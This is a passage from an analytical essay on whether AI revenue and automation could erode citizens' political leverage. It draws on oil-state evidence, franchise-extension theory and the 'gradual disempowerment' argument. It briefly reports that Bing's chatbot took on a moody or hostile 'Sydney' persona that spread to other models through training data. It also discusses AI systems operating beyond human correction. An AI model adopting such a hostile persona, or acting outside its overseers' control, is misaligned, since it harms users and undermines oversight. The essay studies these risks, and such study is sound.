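Neither Brazilian study compared a windfall with an equal amount of tax revenue, so a mayor with more tax revenue might have behaved just as badly. A fairer test would compare two towns whose budgets grew by the same amount, one because officials updated the land register and collected more property tax, the other because a higher oil price raised its royalties. The Brazilian results show that extra money can make local government worse, but not that royalties and transfers do more harm than the same amount of tax revenue would.

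In Colombia, oil has harmed local politics more violently. In *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power and How?*, Carreri and Dube found that when oil prices rose, politicians linked to right-wing paramilitary groups won more often in oil-producing municipalities. Paramilitary violence increased and fewer candidates ran. Elections there still mattered to those in power, and became worth controlling by force. A country where election winners controlled the income from AI might face a similar danger, particularly if armed groups were already active.

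Brazilian mayors answer to federal auditors and national courts, so local results are only limited evidence about a whole country. A national government that depended on AI revenue would have no such authority above it.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions before oil | Stable democracy with a capable civil service | Absolute monarchy with few public services | Dictatorship with few public services |
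| Oil wealth | Fund worth over $300,000 per person in 2025 | Just over $8,000 in rents per person a year, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 in rents per person a year, 1995–2014 |
| Material welfare | Among the highest in the world | Rapid improvement in health and services | Widespread severe poverty |
| Political voice | Competitive elections | The sultan rules, and parties are illegal | The same president since 1979 |

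Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per person and were both very poor in the 1970s. Oman built hospitals and schools, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate fell from 263 to 109 while the president's circle kept most of the oil money. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers share oil wealth widely when they fear revolt and otherwise keep it for themselves and a few allies.

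*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". Many Venezuelans did become very poor when their economy collapsed in the 2010s, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. By 2010, Oman's child mortality was less than a third of the Middle Eastern average. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies generally receive free healthcare and schooling, and many hold secure government jobs.

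Citizens have much less control over who governs them when their government does not depend on them for revenue. By Ross's measure, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had no years of democratic rule between 1960 and 2008. Kuwait has had the most powerful elected parliament of the six, but its emir suspended it in 2024, and Kuwaitis kept their benefits.

A government that stops needing its citizens may keep looking after them for decades, leaving them in much the same position as the woman with the cello. But they would have little protection if a later ruler were less generous. For people worried about AI, this is in some ways a more useful warning than poverty would be.

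A large country may also find it hard to match the Gulf states' generosity. Oman's rents of about $8,000 per person would come to $2.4 trillion a year in a country of 300 million people. Rulers with few citizens can afford to make them all comfortable, but a government with many citizens and modest AI revenue might find it cheaper to satisfy the army and a few companies.

Norway shows that a country can have a great deal of oil and remain democratic. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine cite, hesitates to recommend it as a model. When Norwegians found oil, they already had decades of democracy, little corruption, a working legal system and media that scrutinized the authorities.

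But Norway has never been in the situation that Drago and Laine fear. If about 30% of its revenue comes from oil, about 70% comes from elsewhere, much of it from taxes on what residents earn and spend. In the arithmetic above, it resembles the country where a 10% fall in earnings cuts revenue by 7%. Norwegians therefore still have the fiscal leverage that AI might remove. Botswana is perhaps a harder test. Its mineral exports equaled 35% of its economy in 1995, the highest share in Ross's data, yet it has held competitive elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. But the state has still needed Batswana to staff its offices and army.

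### How far AI revenue would resemble oil revenue

Governments mostly receive oil money directly, through companies they own. The leading American AI developers are private, so a government that wants a share of their income has to tax them. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to protect autocrats only once governments captured the profits, this difference matters. An AI economy in which companies kept most of the money would look more like the oil industry of the 1950s, and the companies, rather than the government, would have unusual power. Governments could change that by nationalizing AI developers, as oil states did with foreign companies in the 1970s.

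A government that taxed private companies would still depend on others for revenue, but on a few firms instead of millions of workers. According to the historical argument behind rentier-state theory, rulers in early modern England and France had to grant representation to the people whose money they needed. This suggests that AI developers would gain political influence as the public lost it. Roughly the reverse happened in Kuwait and Qatar, where rulers became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil.

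AI companies would also find it easier than oil companies to avoid tax, because nobody can move an oil field. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies avoid tax by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Data centers are harder to move once built, but companies can choose where to put the next one. A government that feared losing data centers might keep taxes low and have little revenue to spend on its citizens. This problem would be worse for countries that use AI but do not host any developers.

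Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where people use it. Companies would pay a percentage of what they charge for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, not to businesses that buy AI to make something else. Countries without AI companies could collect it too, and companies could not avoid it by moving profits abroad. It would also make revenue depend partly on residents' spending. But if residents lived on government payments, the government would only be recovering some of its own money, so it would have little reason to want them richer.

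Mahdavy's rentier states earned their revenue from foreigners, so a ruler could prosper even if local people had nothing to spend. An AI company that sells mainly to households in its own country needs those households to have an income, so it might support a public dividend. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and very rich people could eventually trade mostly with one another. Evidence from oil exporters can't settle whether this would work, because they have always sold to economies full of ordinary consumers.

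The Gulf states' reliance on foreign workers is the closest precedent for an economy that runs with little labor from its citizens. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and they do most of the work in private companies. Citizens there have lived well for decades even though the private economy hardly needs their labor. This is evidence against the prediction that governments will quickly abandon people who are no longer productive.

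The precedent is less reassuring about political power. The economy depends on the foreigners who build the towers and staff the hospitals, but they cannot vote, and most need an employer or sponsor to stay in the country. Being needed evidently does not give people influence if those in power can replace them one at a time. Citizens have kept some importance because rulers want them in the police, army and civil service. If AI took over those jobs as well, a ruling family would have less reason to keep its citizens content.

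The established democracies that host leading AI companies already have elections, courts and a free press. Evidence from oil suggests that such institutions often survive a windfall. It is a much weaker guide to whether they would survive if governments also stopped needing nearly everything else the public provides, because oil made these countries richer without putting most of their people out of work. China's government, by contrast, faces no competitive elections and already has large AI companies within its reach. The oil evidence gives it good reason to expect that AI revenue would help it stay in power.

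## How the ability to withhold work gives people power

Oil revenue frees a government from needing to tax its people, but most of them still work, and the economy would stop if they all stayed home. AI could remove that leverage too. No country has lost it yet, so the evidence comes from strikes, revolts, conscript armies and a plague, when people had more leverage than usual or used it successfully. These cases fit the idea that those in power make concessions when refusing would hurt them. It is much less certain that the harm has to come from lost work.

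### Why elites extended the vote

In the early nineteenth century a rich minority controlled most European governments. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that these elites let poorer men vote, even though they could expect higher taxes as a result, because they feared revolution and could not reliably buy it off. They could pay protesters to go home, but once the streets were quiet they would have no reason to keep paying, and the protesters knew it. Extending the vote solved this commitment problem because it let poorer people set taxes in quiet years too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded both men a Nobel prize, says that bad institutions often persist because of a similar problem.

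The argument is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that in any year there is a chance $q$ that the poor are organized enough to threaten revolution, and that the elite pays them a transfer $T$ only in those years. Let $\beta$ be the value people place on money next year relative to money now. In a year when the threat is present, the two offers are worth

$$\text{promise: } T+\frac{\beta q T}{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{vote: } \frac{T}{1-\beta}.$$

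If $T$ is 10, $\beta$ is 0.9 and threats are rare ($q=0.1$), the promise is worth 19 and the vote is worth 100. People who could expect 50 from a revolution would reject the promise and accept the vote. But if threats are frequent ($q=0.9$), the promise is worth 91, so the elite can keep its power by paying.

So a strong labor movement may win benefits instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck gave workers social insurance, but parliament could not appoint ministers until after the First World War. Britain and France had weaker labor movements but extended political power earlier. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in Russia. When the tsar created local assemblies in 1864, peasants got fewer seats in districts where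 they had rebelled more often. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have since posted a correction to their paper, so the Russian evidence is an independent check on this prediction.

History gives the main argument fair support. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 Reform Act, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Reform Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Swedish conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 but accepted it a year later, after mass worker protests and a revolution in Germany. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that English constituencies near the farm riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect reformers.

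But a threat is hard to measure, and an economic slump might cause both protest and reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes the economist Roger Congleton, who points out that governments adopted nearly all these reforms under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect.

### Why a basic income might not last

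A basic income that people win while they still have jobs would have the same weakness as the elite's promise. Suppose that in 2030, when a general strike could still cripple the economy, a government offers every adult a generous payment in return for accepting automation. By 2050, machines do the work. If only the threat of a strike supported the payment, $q$ is now zero, and people in 2030 should have valued the offer at only the few payments they would receive before losing their leverage.

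Most people in rich countries already have the vote, which is supposed to be the solution. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They defend this by noting that excluding people becomes hard after political parties have formed. That is reasonable for the twentieth century, but it is uncertain whether excluding people would still be hard after AI had displaced most workers.

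In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor threaten to seize the elite's wealth, not to strike. Unemployed people could make the same threat, and they would have plenty of free time to carry it out. Displacement would therefore leave people powerless only if revolt also became ineffective. Their *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) adds repression to the elite's options, and the outcome then depends heavily on how much repression costs.

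A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how the two costs work together. Suppose an economy produces 100, and people will strike unless the elite gives them what they ask. The elite can concede, sit out the strike, or break it by force. It will concede no more than the cheaper of the other two options would cost:

$$\text{largest concession}=\min(\text{cost of the strike},\ \text{cost of repression}).$$

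| | Cost of strike | Cost of repression | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Only repression gets cheaper | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Only strikes get less harmful | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Both change | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Either change alone would reduce people's leverage from 20 to 5. The loss may also come late and quickly. If the cost of a strike fell by 5 a year from 60, the largest concession people could win would stay at 20 for eight years, because repression would still cost less than the strike. Over the next three years it would fall to 5. People who judged their strength by the concessions they were currently getting would have little warning.

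People's share of output could shrink while the amount they received grew. If AI raised output to 1,000 and both costs stayed at 5% of it, people could get 50, more than twice what they had before but a much smaller fraction of the total. Real elites disagree among themselves and misjudge costs, so actual bargains would be messier than this example.

### Being hard to replace

The economic damage from a strike depends on how much output the economy loses after employers replace the strikers as well as they can, not directly on the strikers' wages. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed US ports from Maine to Texas. They were roughly 0.03% of American workers, but within three days employers had agreed to raise their pay by 62% over six years. By contrast, when around 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors,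 military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept most planes flying.

The labor share of income is therefore a poor measure of workers' leverage. Strikes would achieve very little if AI systems could immediately take over from anyone who walked out, even if the labor share were still 60%. And if the share fell to 2% but 500 technicians were the only people who could restart the power grid after a failure, they could still stop nearly everything.

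The technicians' power may not help everyone else. Paying 500 technicians $2 million each costs $1 billion, while paying 250 million adults $24,000 a year costs $6 trillion. A government would much rather pay the technicians, and they might well accept. Owners would also have an unusually strong reason to automate those 500 jobs next.

Some strikes work mainly by winning public sympathy. In their study of US teacher strikes, Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich (2019) note that union leaders often try to persuade the public that it shares the strikers' interests. A school strike puts pressure on the state because it inconveniences parents, who can vote, not because the state loses sales. Its power therefore depends on elections as well as on the teachers' work.

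### Who takes part in revolts that lead to democracy

If economic leverage matters, revolts by people whose work the economy needs should lead to democracy more often than other revolts. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, recorded who dominated each major movement against a government from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers and rarely followed peasant revolts. The journal version, *Who Revolts?*, describes the result for industrial workers as very robust and the evidence for middle-class movements as mixed.

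A purely economic explanation has trouble accounting for the peasants, who grew the food everyone else ate but were scattered across the countryside. Industrial workers had unions, foreign allies and their own parties, which helped them act together, and Dahlum and colleagues put more weight on these advantages than on lost production. Workers may also have chosen to rise up when a regime already looked weak. An earlier version of the study, *Who Revolt?*, includes tests for this, but because the study is observational, they can't fully rule it out.

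Research on unions also suggests that organization matters a lot. *Striking it Free?* (2017) finds that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to succeed, and to lead to democracy, when national trade unions took part. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed in the short term but no more likely to produce democracy. The United States Institute of Peace (2022) examined about 1,600 protests and similar events during 72 political transitions and found that democracy was more likely when workers mobilized. Unions have members in many towns and can also stop work, so these studies can't show how well a similar organization of people without jobs would do.

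In a rival account, educated people matter most. Kurzman and Leahey (2004), in *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, found that countries with more university-educated adults made larger democratic gains from 1989 to 1996. Teachers and writers can rarely shut down an economy, so they presumably had some other influence, though educated workers are also harder to replace.

Protest may have become less effective well before AI took many jobs. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) examined pro-democracy campaigns of at least 1,000 people in autocracies between 1900 and 2019. It used a new dataset of 1,452 movements, described in *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025). Such campaigns made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, and the effect was strongest just before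 2000. That peak would flatten noticeably only if more than 20 of the successful campaigns had failed. The later decline is less certain, because about ten more successes after 2010 would have removed much of it.

These dates do not match the economic explanation well. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) cites evidence that labor's share of income fell by about 5 percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. Protest was therefore most effective while labor's share was falling. Dahl and colleagues suspect that changes in rulers' incentives and in international politics explain more. For instance, the end of the Cold War left many dictators without a foreign sponsor.

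### Armies and taxes on the rich

Governments have also needed ordinary people as soldiers. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), compared taxes in twenty countries over two centuries and found that giving more people the vote did little to raise top tax rates, while mass warfare did much more. Countries that mobilized large armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich far more than countries that stayed out. The top US income tax rate went from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918.

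The comparison of countries that did and did not mobilize is fairly convincing evidence that mobilizing for war raised taxes on the rich, since no country went to war in order to raise them. It is weaker evidence about the power to withhold work. Conscripts could not legally refuse to serve, and Scheve and Stasavage think taxes rose mainly because people thought it fair for the rich to pay more when poor families' sons were being conscripted. Governments may also have feared mutiny, but researchers can't tell from tax rates whether governments acted out of fear or fairness.

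Their finding about voting counts against Acemoglu and Robinson's view that extending the vote leads to redistribution. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but the First World War may explain some of the increase. School enrollment is better evidence for their view. The share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, so new voters may have gained more from public spending than from higher tax rates on the rich.

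Ordinary people in rich democracies have already lost most of this military leverage. The US ended conscription in 1973, and by 1988 its top income tax rate had fallen from 70% to 28%, though other things also changed in those years, including economic ideas and competition from abroad. If the end of the mass army did reduce ordinary people's bargaining power, they got a smaller share but still lived in a working democracy.

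### What happened when labor became scarce

The Black Death is the clearest case of workers suddenly becoming harder to replace. From 1347 to 1351, it killed between a third and half of Europe's population. English landowners quickly passed laws that capped wages at pre-plague levels and punished workers who left their masters. Wages rose anyway, and real wages roughly doubled over the next century. Serfdom, under which peasants owed labor to a lord and could not freely leave, had largely disappeared from England by 1500.

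The plague is better evidence about labor scarcity than any strike because where it struck did not depend on local politics. But the higher wages that followed don't by themselves show that workers gained political power, since each worker also produced more with fewer people on the same land. In *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021), Gingerich and Vogler found that German areas with more plague deaths developed more inclusive local institutions, and that centuries later their voters gave less support to conservative and Nazi parties. Many other things could have contributed over such a long period.

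Labor scarcity did not help workers everywhere. Landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom, and in Egypt a united class of military landholders kept exploiting the surviving peasants. When workers become more valuable, rulers gain more from forcing them to stay. In the example above, the cost of a strike rises, but people benefit only if repression is also expensive.

AI would make labor less scarce, so the more relevant part of this history is the recovery of the English population. Real wages fell a long way during the sixteenth century, and people lost much of the income they had gained from scarcity, but serfdom did not return. This is probably the most hopeful precedent for rights surviving a fall in workers' bargaining power. However, landowners still needed people to bring in the harvest, and the owners of an automated farm would not.

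### Three views of elites after AI

Carvalho argues that the threats of strikes and revolt once made elites share power, and that AI would remove both by making strikes less damaging and surveillance more effective at preventing revolt. He cites research showing that Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems help suppress it. He points out that even feudal lords depended on their stewards, butchers and blacksmiths. But a family with enough robots could grow its own food and build its own houses, and it would buy so little that a government would have few transactions to tax.

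In Carvalho's scenario, the power to strike passes from workers to the companies that supply AI, which could withhold machine labor from a whole country. This depends on a few companies controlling the best systems, and Carvalho accepts that cheap models available to everyone would remove much of the threat. He thinks elites could stop needing workers in either case.

In Saint-Paul's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, owners' one remaining reason to care about the public is that they need customers. He assumes that owners hold political power and that people buy goods in a fixed order, necessities first. Suppose workers earn 100, and each good sells for 1 and costs owners 0.5 to make. Workers then buy the first 100 goods on the list. The owner who makes the 133rd sells nothing unless workers get another 33 or so, which would take a 50% tax on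 all profits. That owner wants a basic income, or limits on AI to protect middle-class jobs. The owners of the first 100 goods already have everyone as a customer, so they would pay the tax without selling any more.

If one owner decides policy, the outcome depends on what that owner sells. If owners lobby against one another, Saint-Paul finds that the makers of necessities can outbid the rest and get a tax of zero. When wages are zero, his equations imply no mass-market sales at any tax rate, so his model fits a low-wage economy better than one where nobody works.

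Boix thinks voters have much more influence. In his account, democracy lasts when those who lose elections find it easier to accept the winners' policies than to exclude the winners from power. AI makes acceptance harder by widening inequality, but elections push politicians to respond with retraining, transfers or regulation, which can reduce the conflict. He considers a full democratic crisis unlikely in rich countries but worries more about poorer ones, which could lose their factories to automated plants abroad and have less money to compensate workers.

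Boix also expected AI wealth to be easy to move across borders, so its owners would have less to fear from voters and be more willing to tolerate elections. His newer paper, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), instead emphasizes that AI has required heavy investment in fixed assets, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in controlling their regulators. Since data centers are hard to move, their owners have more to gain from influencing whoever taxes them.

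Carvalho, Saint-Paul and Boix disagree mostly about whom elites would still need. In Carvalho's scenario they need nobody, which requires the most capable AI of the three. In Saint-Paul's they need customers, so even self-interested owners would not all want the public to be poor. In Boix's they need voters. His scenario is the closest to how rich democracies work now, and it depends on politicians continuing to need votes more than money.

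### Rights won without economic power

Women gained the vote in many countries when few married women had paid jobs. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, not fear of revolution, mostly explain why women gained the vote in Britain. They argue that this fits their theory because votes for women did not threaten to move much money from rich to poor, so elites had less reason to resist.

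But votes for women changed how governments spent money. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) compared US states that gave women the vote at different times. Public health spending rose soon after women gained the vote, and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%. Politicians evidently responded to new voters who had gained no new ability to strike. Retirees have similarly succeeded in protecting their pensions, though they have no work to withhold.

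These cases are good evidence that votes can count even without economic leverage. But both groups lived among working people who often took their side, and meeting their demands cost a modest share of national income. A population without jobs would need a far larger share, and few of its allies would have work to withhold. On the other hand, if AI made an economy ten times richer, even a fairly stingy elite could afford to keep everyone comfortable.

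### Competition for votes

Competition among elites may also lead a politician to extend the vote in the hope of winning the new voters' support. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed Britain's 1867 voting reform after defeating a milder Liberal bill. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was trying to win votes, because his act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where Conservatives were strong, and his party lost the next election. They think he wanted to control the terms of a reform he could no longer prevent.

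The defeat is weak evidence about his motives, since politicians often misjudge elections. Another explanation, from Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), is that much of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to provide things like clean water instead of favors for a few supporters. If so, some powerful people shared power because they expected to benefit from better government, and others might do the same in the future.

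In an existing democracy, people already have the vote, and a party that promised to cut payments most voters lived on would struggle to win. This is the strongest reason to expect that people without jobs would keep some influence. Campaign money could weaken that influence. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of US households supplied 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. These households gave about as much as labor unions in the 1980s and four times as much by 2012. If mass displacement deprived unions of their dues, the main organized counterweight to wealthy donors would disappear unless somebody replaced it.

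Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn that inequality and weak democracy could reinforce each other. Their recommendations include promoting unions, especially in white-collar fields. This would work best before AI displaces workers, while union members can still strike.

### Whether wealth protects democracy

Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and none in countries above $10,000. On that record, the rich democracies that host AI companies look very safe from collapse.

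The record has become less reassuring since then. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, although Hungary's income was well above Boix's threshold. Dahl and colleagues note that other researchers question whether high incomes still protect democracies. Elected leaders can also weaken courts and newspapers for years without a single event that historians would count as a collapse.

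Every rich democracy in the data got rich with its citizens at work. High incomes came together with educated workforces, broad tax bases and employers who needed staff, so nobody can tell which of these protected democracy. AI wealth might protect democracy just as well if people tolerate losing elections because they are comfortable, but it would not if elites tolerated democracy because they needed workers.

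### How far norms and laws bind

Most politicians in established democracies obey court rulings without first calculating how much harm a revolt would do, and many sincerely believe that everyone should have a say. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that values were not the main cause of voting reforms, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet countries extended the vote decades apart, usually after unrest. This is a good argument, but we can infer little from it about whether values can preserve a democracy that has existed for a century.

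Carvalho thinks these values would eventually weaken because elites would no longer meet other people at work or in shops. But in many democracies rich people already live fairly separate lives and mostly still accept election results, so the weakening could take generations, if it happened at all.

Laws alone are less dependable than the ability to withhold work. The English wage caps had the full support of the landowning class but failed within decades, because individual landowners needed workers badly enough to break them. A law that protected the public after AI displaced labor would be vulnerable for the opposite reason, because those with the power to break it would lose little if they did.

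Rulers have often kept to such laws because they needed other people's help to break them. In the autumn of 1918 German sailors refused orders, soldiers and workers joined them, and the monarchy fell within two weeks. Boix suggests that governments might one day have a fully robotic police force. A ruler could order that force to clear a square without worrying that its members would refuse because they had friends in the crowd.

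## What would still let people direct institutions and AI systems

Germany's rulers could not stay in power in 1918 without other people's cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. AI could gradually end this dependence without a coup, a rogue machine or a sudden breakthrough. They call this process gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

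### How a loss in one area spreads

People influence the economy largely through their spending, which makes up about 70% of US GDP. A company that wants to grow usually has to make something people will pay for. But most people get their money from work, so if AI takes over the work and nothing replaces the wages, companies will increasingly produce for other buyers. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and need most people to obey the law without coercion.

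The cultural part of the argument is less familiar. Ideas and customs have spread only through people, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and absorbed much of what a society reads. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

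People often count on one of these areas to correct another. Voters can regulate a company, and a newspaper can embarrass a minister. But one area's influence on another can also do damage, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A company that replaced its staff with AI could spend some of the savings lobbying against a tax to support the people it had laid off.

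Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the government pays an income to everyone who has lost a wage, people can buy things again, but the government gains economic leverage over them. They would then depend more on elections at a time when elected officials needed them less.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that makes a manager approve every decision may lose business to a faster one that doesn't, and a government may automate its army because a rival has. But competition matters much less when the same rule applies to every competitor. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit of large passenger jets, although autopilots do most of the flying, and no airline loses business over it because its rivals have to do the same.

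Kulveit and colleagues accept that rules requiring human oversight could help, but they expect people to evade them more as they become more costly, and countries without them to pull ahead. A rule requiring a second pilot adds only a little to the price of a ticket, whereas a rule that halved a country's growth would be much harder to keep.

### Growing richer while directing less

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their economic influence declines, is easy to miss because the usual statistics look good. Suppose that people direct all the spending in an economy at the start, that their spending then grows by 5% a year, and that the whole economy grows by 20% a year. After $t$ years they direct a share of

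$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.20}\right)^{t}=0.875^{t}.$$

| Years | People's spending (start = 1) | Whole economy (start = 1) | Share that people direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 26% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 38.3 | 7% |

After twenty years people are 2.7 times richer and direct about 7% of the economy. If they had started out directing 70% of spending, as American consumers do now, they would end up directing about 5%.

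These growth rates are invented, and no large economy has ever grown by 20% a year for two decades. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If people's spending grew by 2% a year and the economy by 4%, people would still direct 68% after twenty years.

Higher incomes may not help people much in buying things that stay scarce. If land prices rose as fast as the economy in the table, a plot of land would cost about 14 times as much relative to people's incomes as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became hard to afford, which they call absolute disempowerment.

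A small share of spending does not always mean a loss of control. A family that eats a tenth of its harvest and plants the rest still runs the farm. An economy growing by 20% a year would have to put much of its output into building more machines, but the public might own those machines and have voted to build them. Control therefore depends largely on who decides how the other 93% is spent.

### Losing influence to people and losing it to AI systems

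A few thousand shareholders might make those decisions, or AI systems might make them with little supervision. Which of them decides may not matter for most people's incomes. In the model Growiec and colleagues use, income that goes to foreign owners has the same effect on inequality among a country's residents as income that autonomous AI keeps.

People who have lost influence to other people can still hope to win it back politically. Owners can quarrel with one another, change their minds or lose a lawsuit, and their heirs may want something else. But if nobody can correct the AI systems, even a sympathetic president or a generous billionaire can't return control to the public.

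Each kind of loss can happen without the other. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that an automated drone army would carry out a government's unlawful orders, when trained soldiers would be more likely to object. The machines would obey their commander, and the public would lose influence to the commander. Conversely, elections and courts might work properly while ministers did not know whether the AI systems managing the power grid were following parliament's policy.

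Many of the cases that Kulveit and colleagues describe fall in between. A chief executive may have the legal right to overrule the AI system that makes her company's investments, but if doing so would bankrupt the company within a year, she has little real choice. The system has not seized anything from her, and no other person is giving her orders.

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would spread power among people, but would not help if the companies could not control their own systems. Making AI systems reliably obedient would solve that control problem, but could concentrate power further, because a small group in charge of the systems would need fewer human helpers.

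### What voters can still do

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on whether to restrict data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

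Opposition to data centers had crossed party lines months earlier. The British MP Byrne (2026) notes in *A Piece of the Machine* that by August, both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, had called for a halt to new ones. Amodei thinks hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, people used their votes to express a view on AI's economic effects, which were not on the ballot.

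These votes are good evidence that ordinary people can still defeat some of the richest companies in the world. They worked because AI depends on large buildings that need permission, and local law gave residents a say in that decision. But a company that loses in one town can try another town or country, and state legislatures can often override local rules. A land-use vote also can't determine what the AI systems inside the building do or who gets the money they earn. Most of the voters lived in households that still worked and paid taxes, so the results are weak evidence of how much a population without jobs could achieve.

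Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond briefly to the fear of gradual disempowerment in *How to Count AIs*, writing that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Voters could, for example, ban AI from critical industries or let an AI-run business grow only if it had a good safety record. This answer is correct about formal powers, but it does not explain why governments would keep obeying voters whose work and taxes they no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

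### What the law needs in order to work

The same paper makes a more original point about law, that a court has to know whom to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that notices its user's slow home internet connection and offers to improve it. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use that connection.

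Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. AI agents would have to act through one to take any significant public action, and each action would carry a digital certificate recorded in a public registry. Courts could then trace an action to the company's owners, fine the company or confiscate its assets. The scheme is practical in many ways, since web browsers already check certificates billions of times a day. However, it would also let AI-run companies accumulate property, which could speed up the shift that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Arbel and colleagues reply that the wealth from automation will go to somebody anyway, and that governments can tax these companies and redistribute the money.

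Laws also need people or machines to carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still officially make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Amodei proposes safeguards against the state misusing AI. Courts or a legal panel could have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, could use AI at least as capable as the government's. He also wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. This last proposal is more credible because it would bind the company he runs, though strict rules can also burden smaller rivals more than a large firm.

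### Spending and owning

Consumers can punish a company by buying from someone else. This requires money and an alternative, and people might have neither if the same three companies sold them everything and supported the fund that paid their income. Boycotts also cost companies less as people's share of spending shrinks. Owning part of the economy might give people more secure influence.

Trammell and Ho, economics researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, compare the main proposals for sharing wealth after AI can do nearly all human work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) ranks the proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce the income. A universal basic income ranks near the bottom because people control those companies only by voting for a government that can tax and regulate them. A public fund owns shares, so the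 state can also influence companies as a shareholder, even if they move abroad. Giving each person their own shares lets people influence companies without going through the state.

| Design | Who votes the shares | Who can sell them | Who can take the benefit away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | The existing owners | The existing owners | The legislature, by cutting the payment |
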